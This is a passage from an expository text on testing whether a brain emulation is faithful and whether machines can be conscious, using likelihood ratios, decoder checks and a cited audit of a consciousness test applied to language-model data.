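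In the earlier invented example, an answer of "same" raised the probability of fidelity from 50% to only about 51% when the alteration had damaged self-monitoring. A decoder check that 95% of faithful emulations pass, but only 40% of these altered ones do, would add stronger evidence. If the decoder's errors are independent of errors in the report, passing the check would raise the probability to about 71%. Engineers could measure the real rates by testing the decoder on copies they had deliberately altered.

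The reply has limits even here. If Dave had always described his anxiety as excitement, his decoder would also label it as excitement. A decoder could also make a faithful emulation look altered if the emulation produced the same feeling through slightly different activity.

The reply doesn't work when the question is whether an emulation feels anything. People's reports show that certain brain activity accompanies certain experiences in living brains. Doctors who apply the complexity index to a silent patient reasonably assume that the patient's brain works like the brains of people who can speak. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue will not make the same assumption about a computer. An accurate emulation will reproduce Dave's patterns of activity, eye movements and complexity score whether or not it feels anything. For this question, every check therefore has a likelihood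 ratio of 1, as does the subject's own report.

Researchers can at least check whether a test still works statistically on a new kind of system. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) examines a test that looks for all-or-nothing responses, which some theories associate with information becoming conscious. Applied without adjustment to simulated data from a language model, the test indicated two distinct states in 651 of 1,000 datasets in which the responses were actually gradual. The researchers could identify this error because they knew how they had generated the data. To check in the same way whether a test correctly detects consciousness in machines, they would need some machines already known to be conscious and others known not to be.
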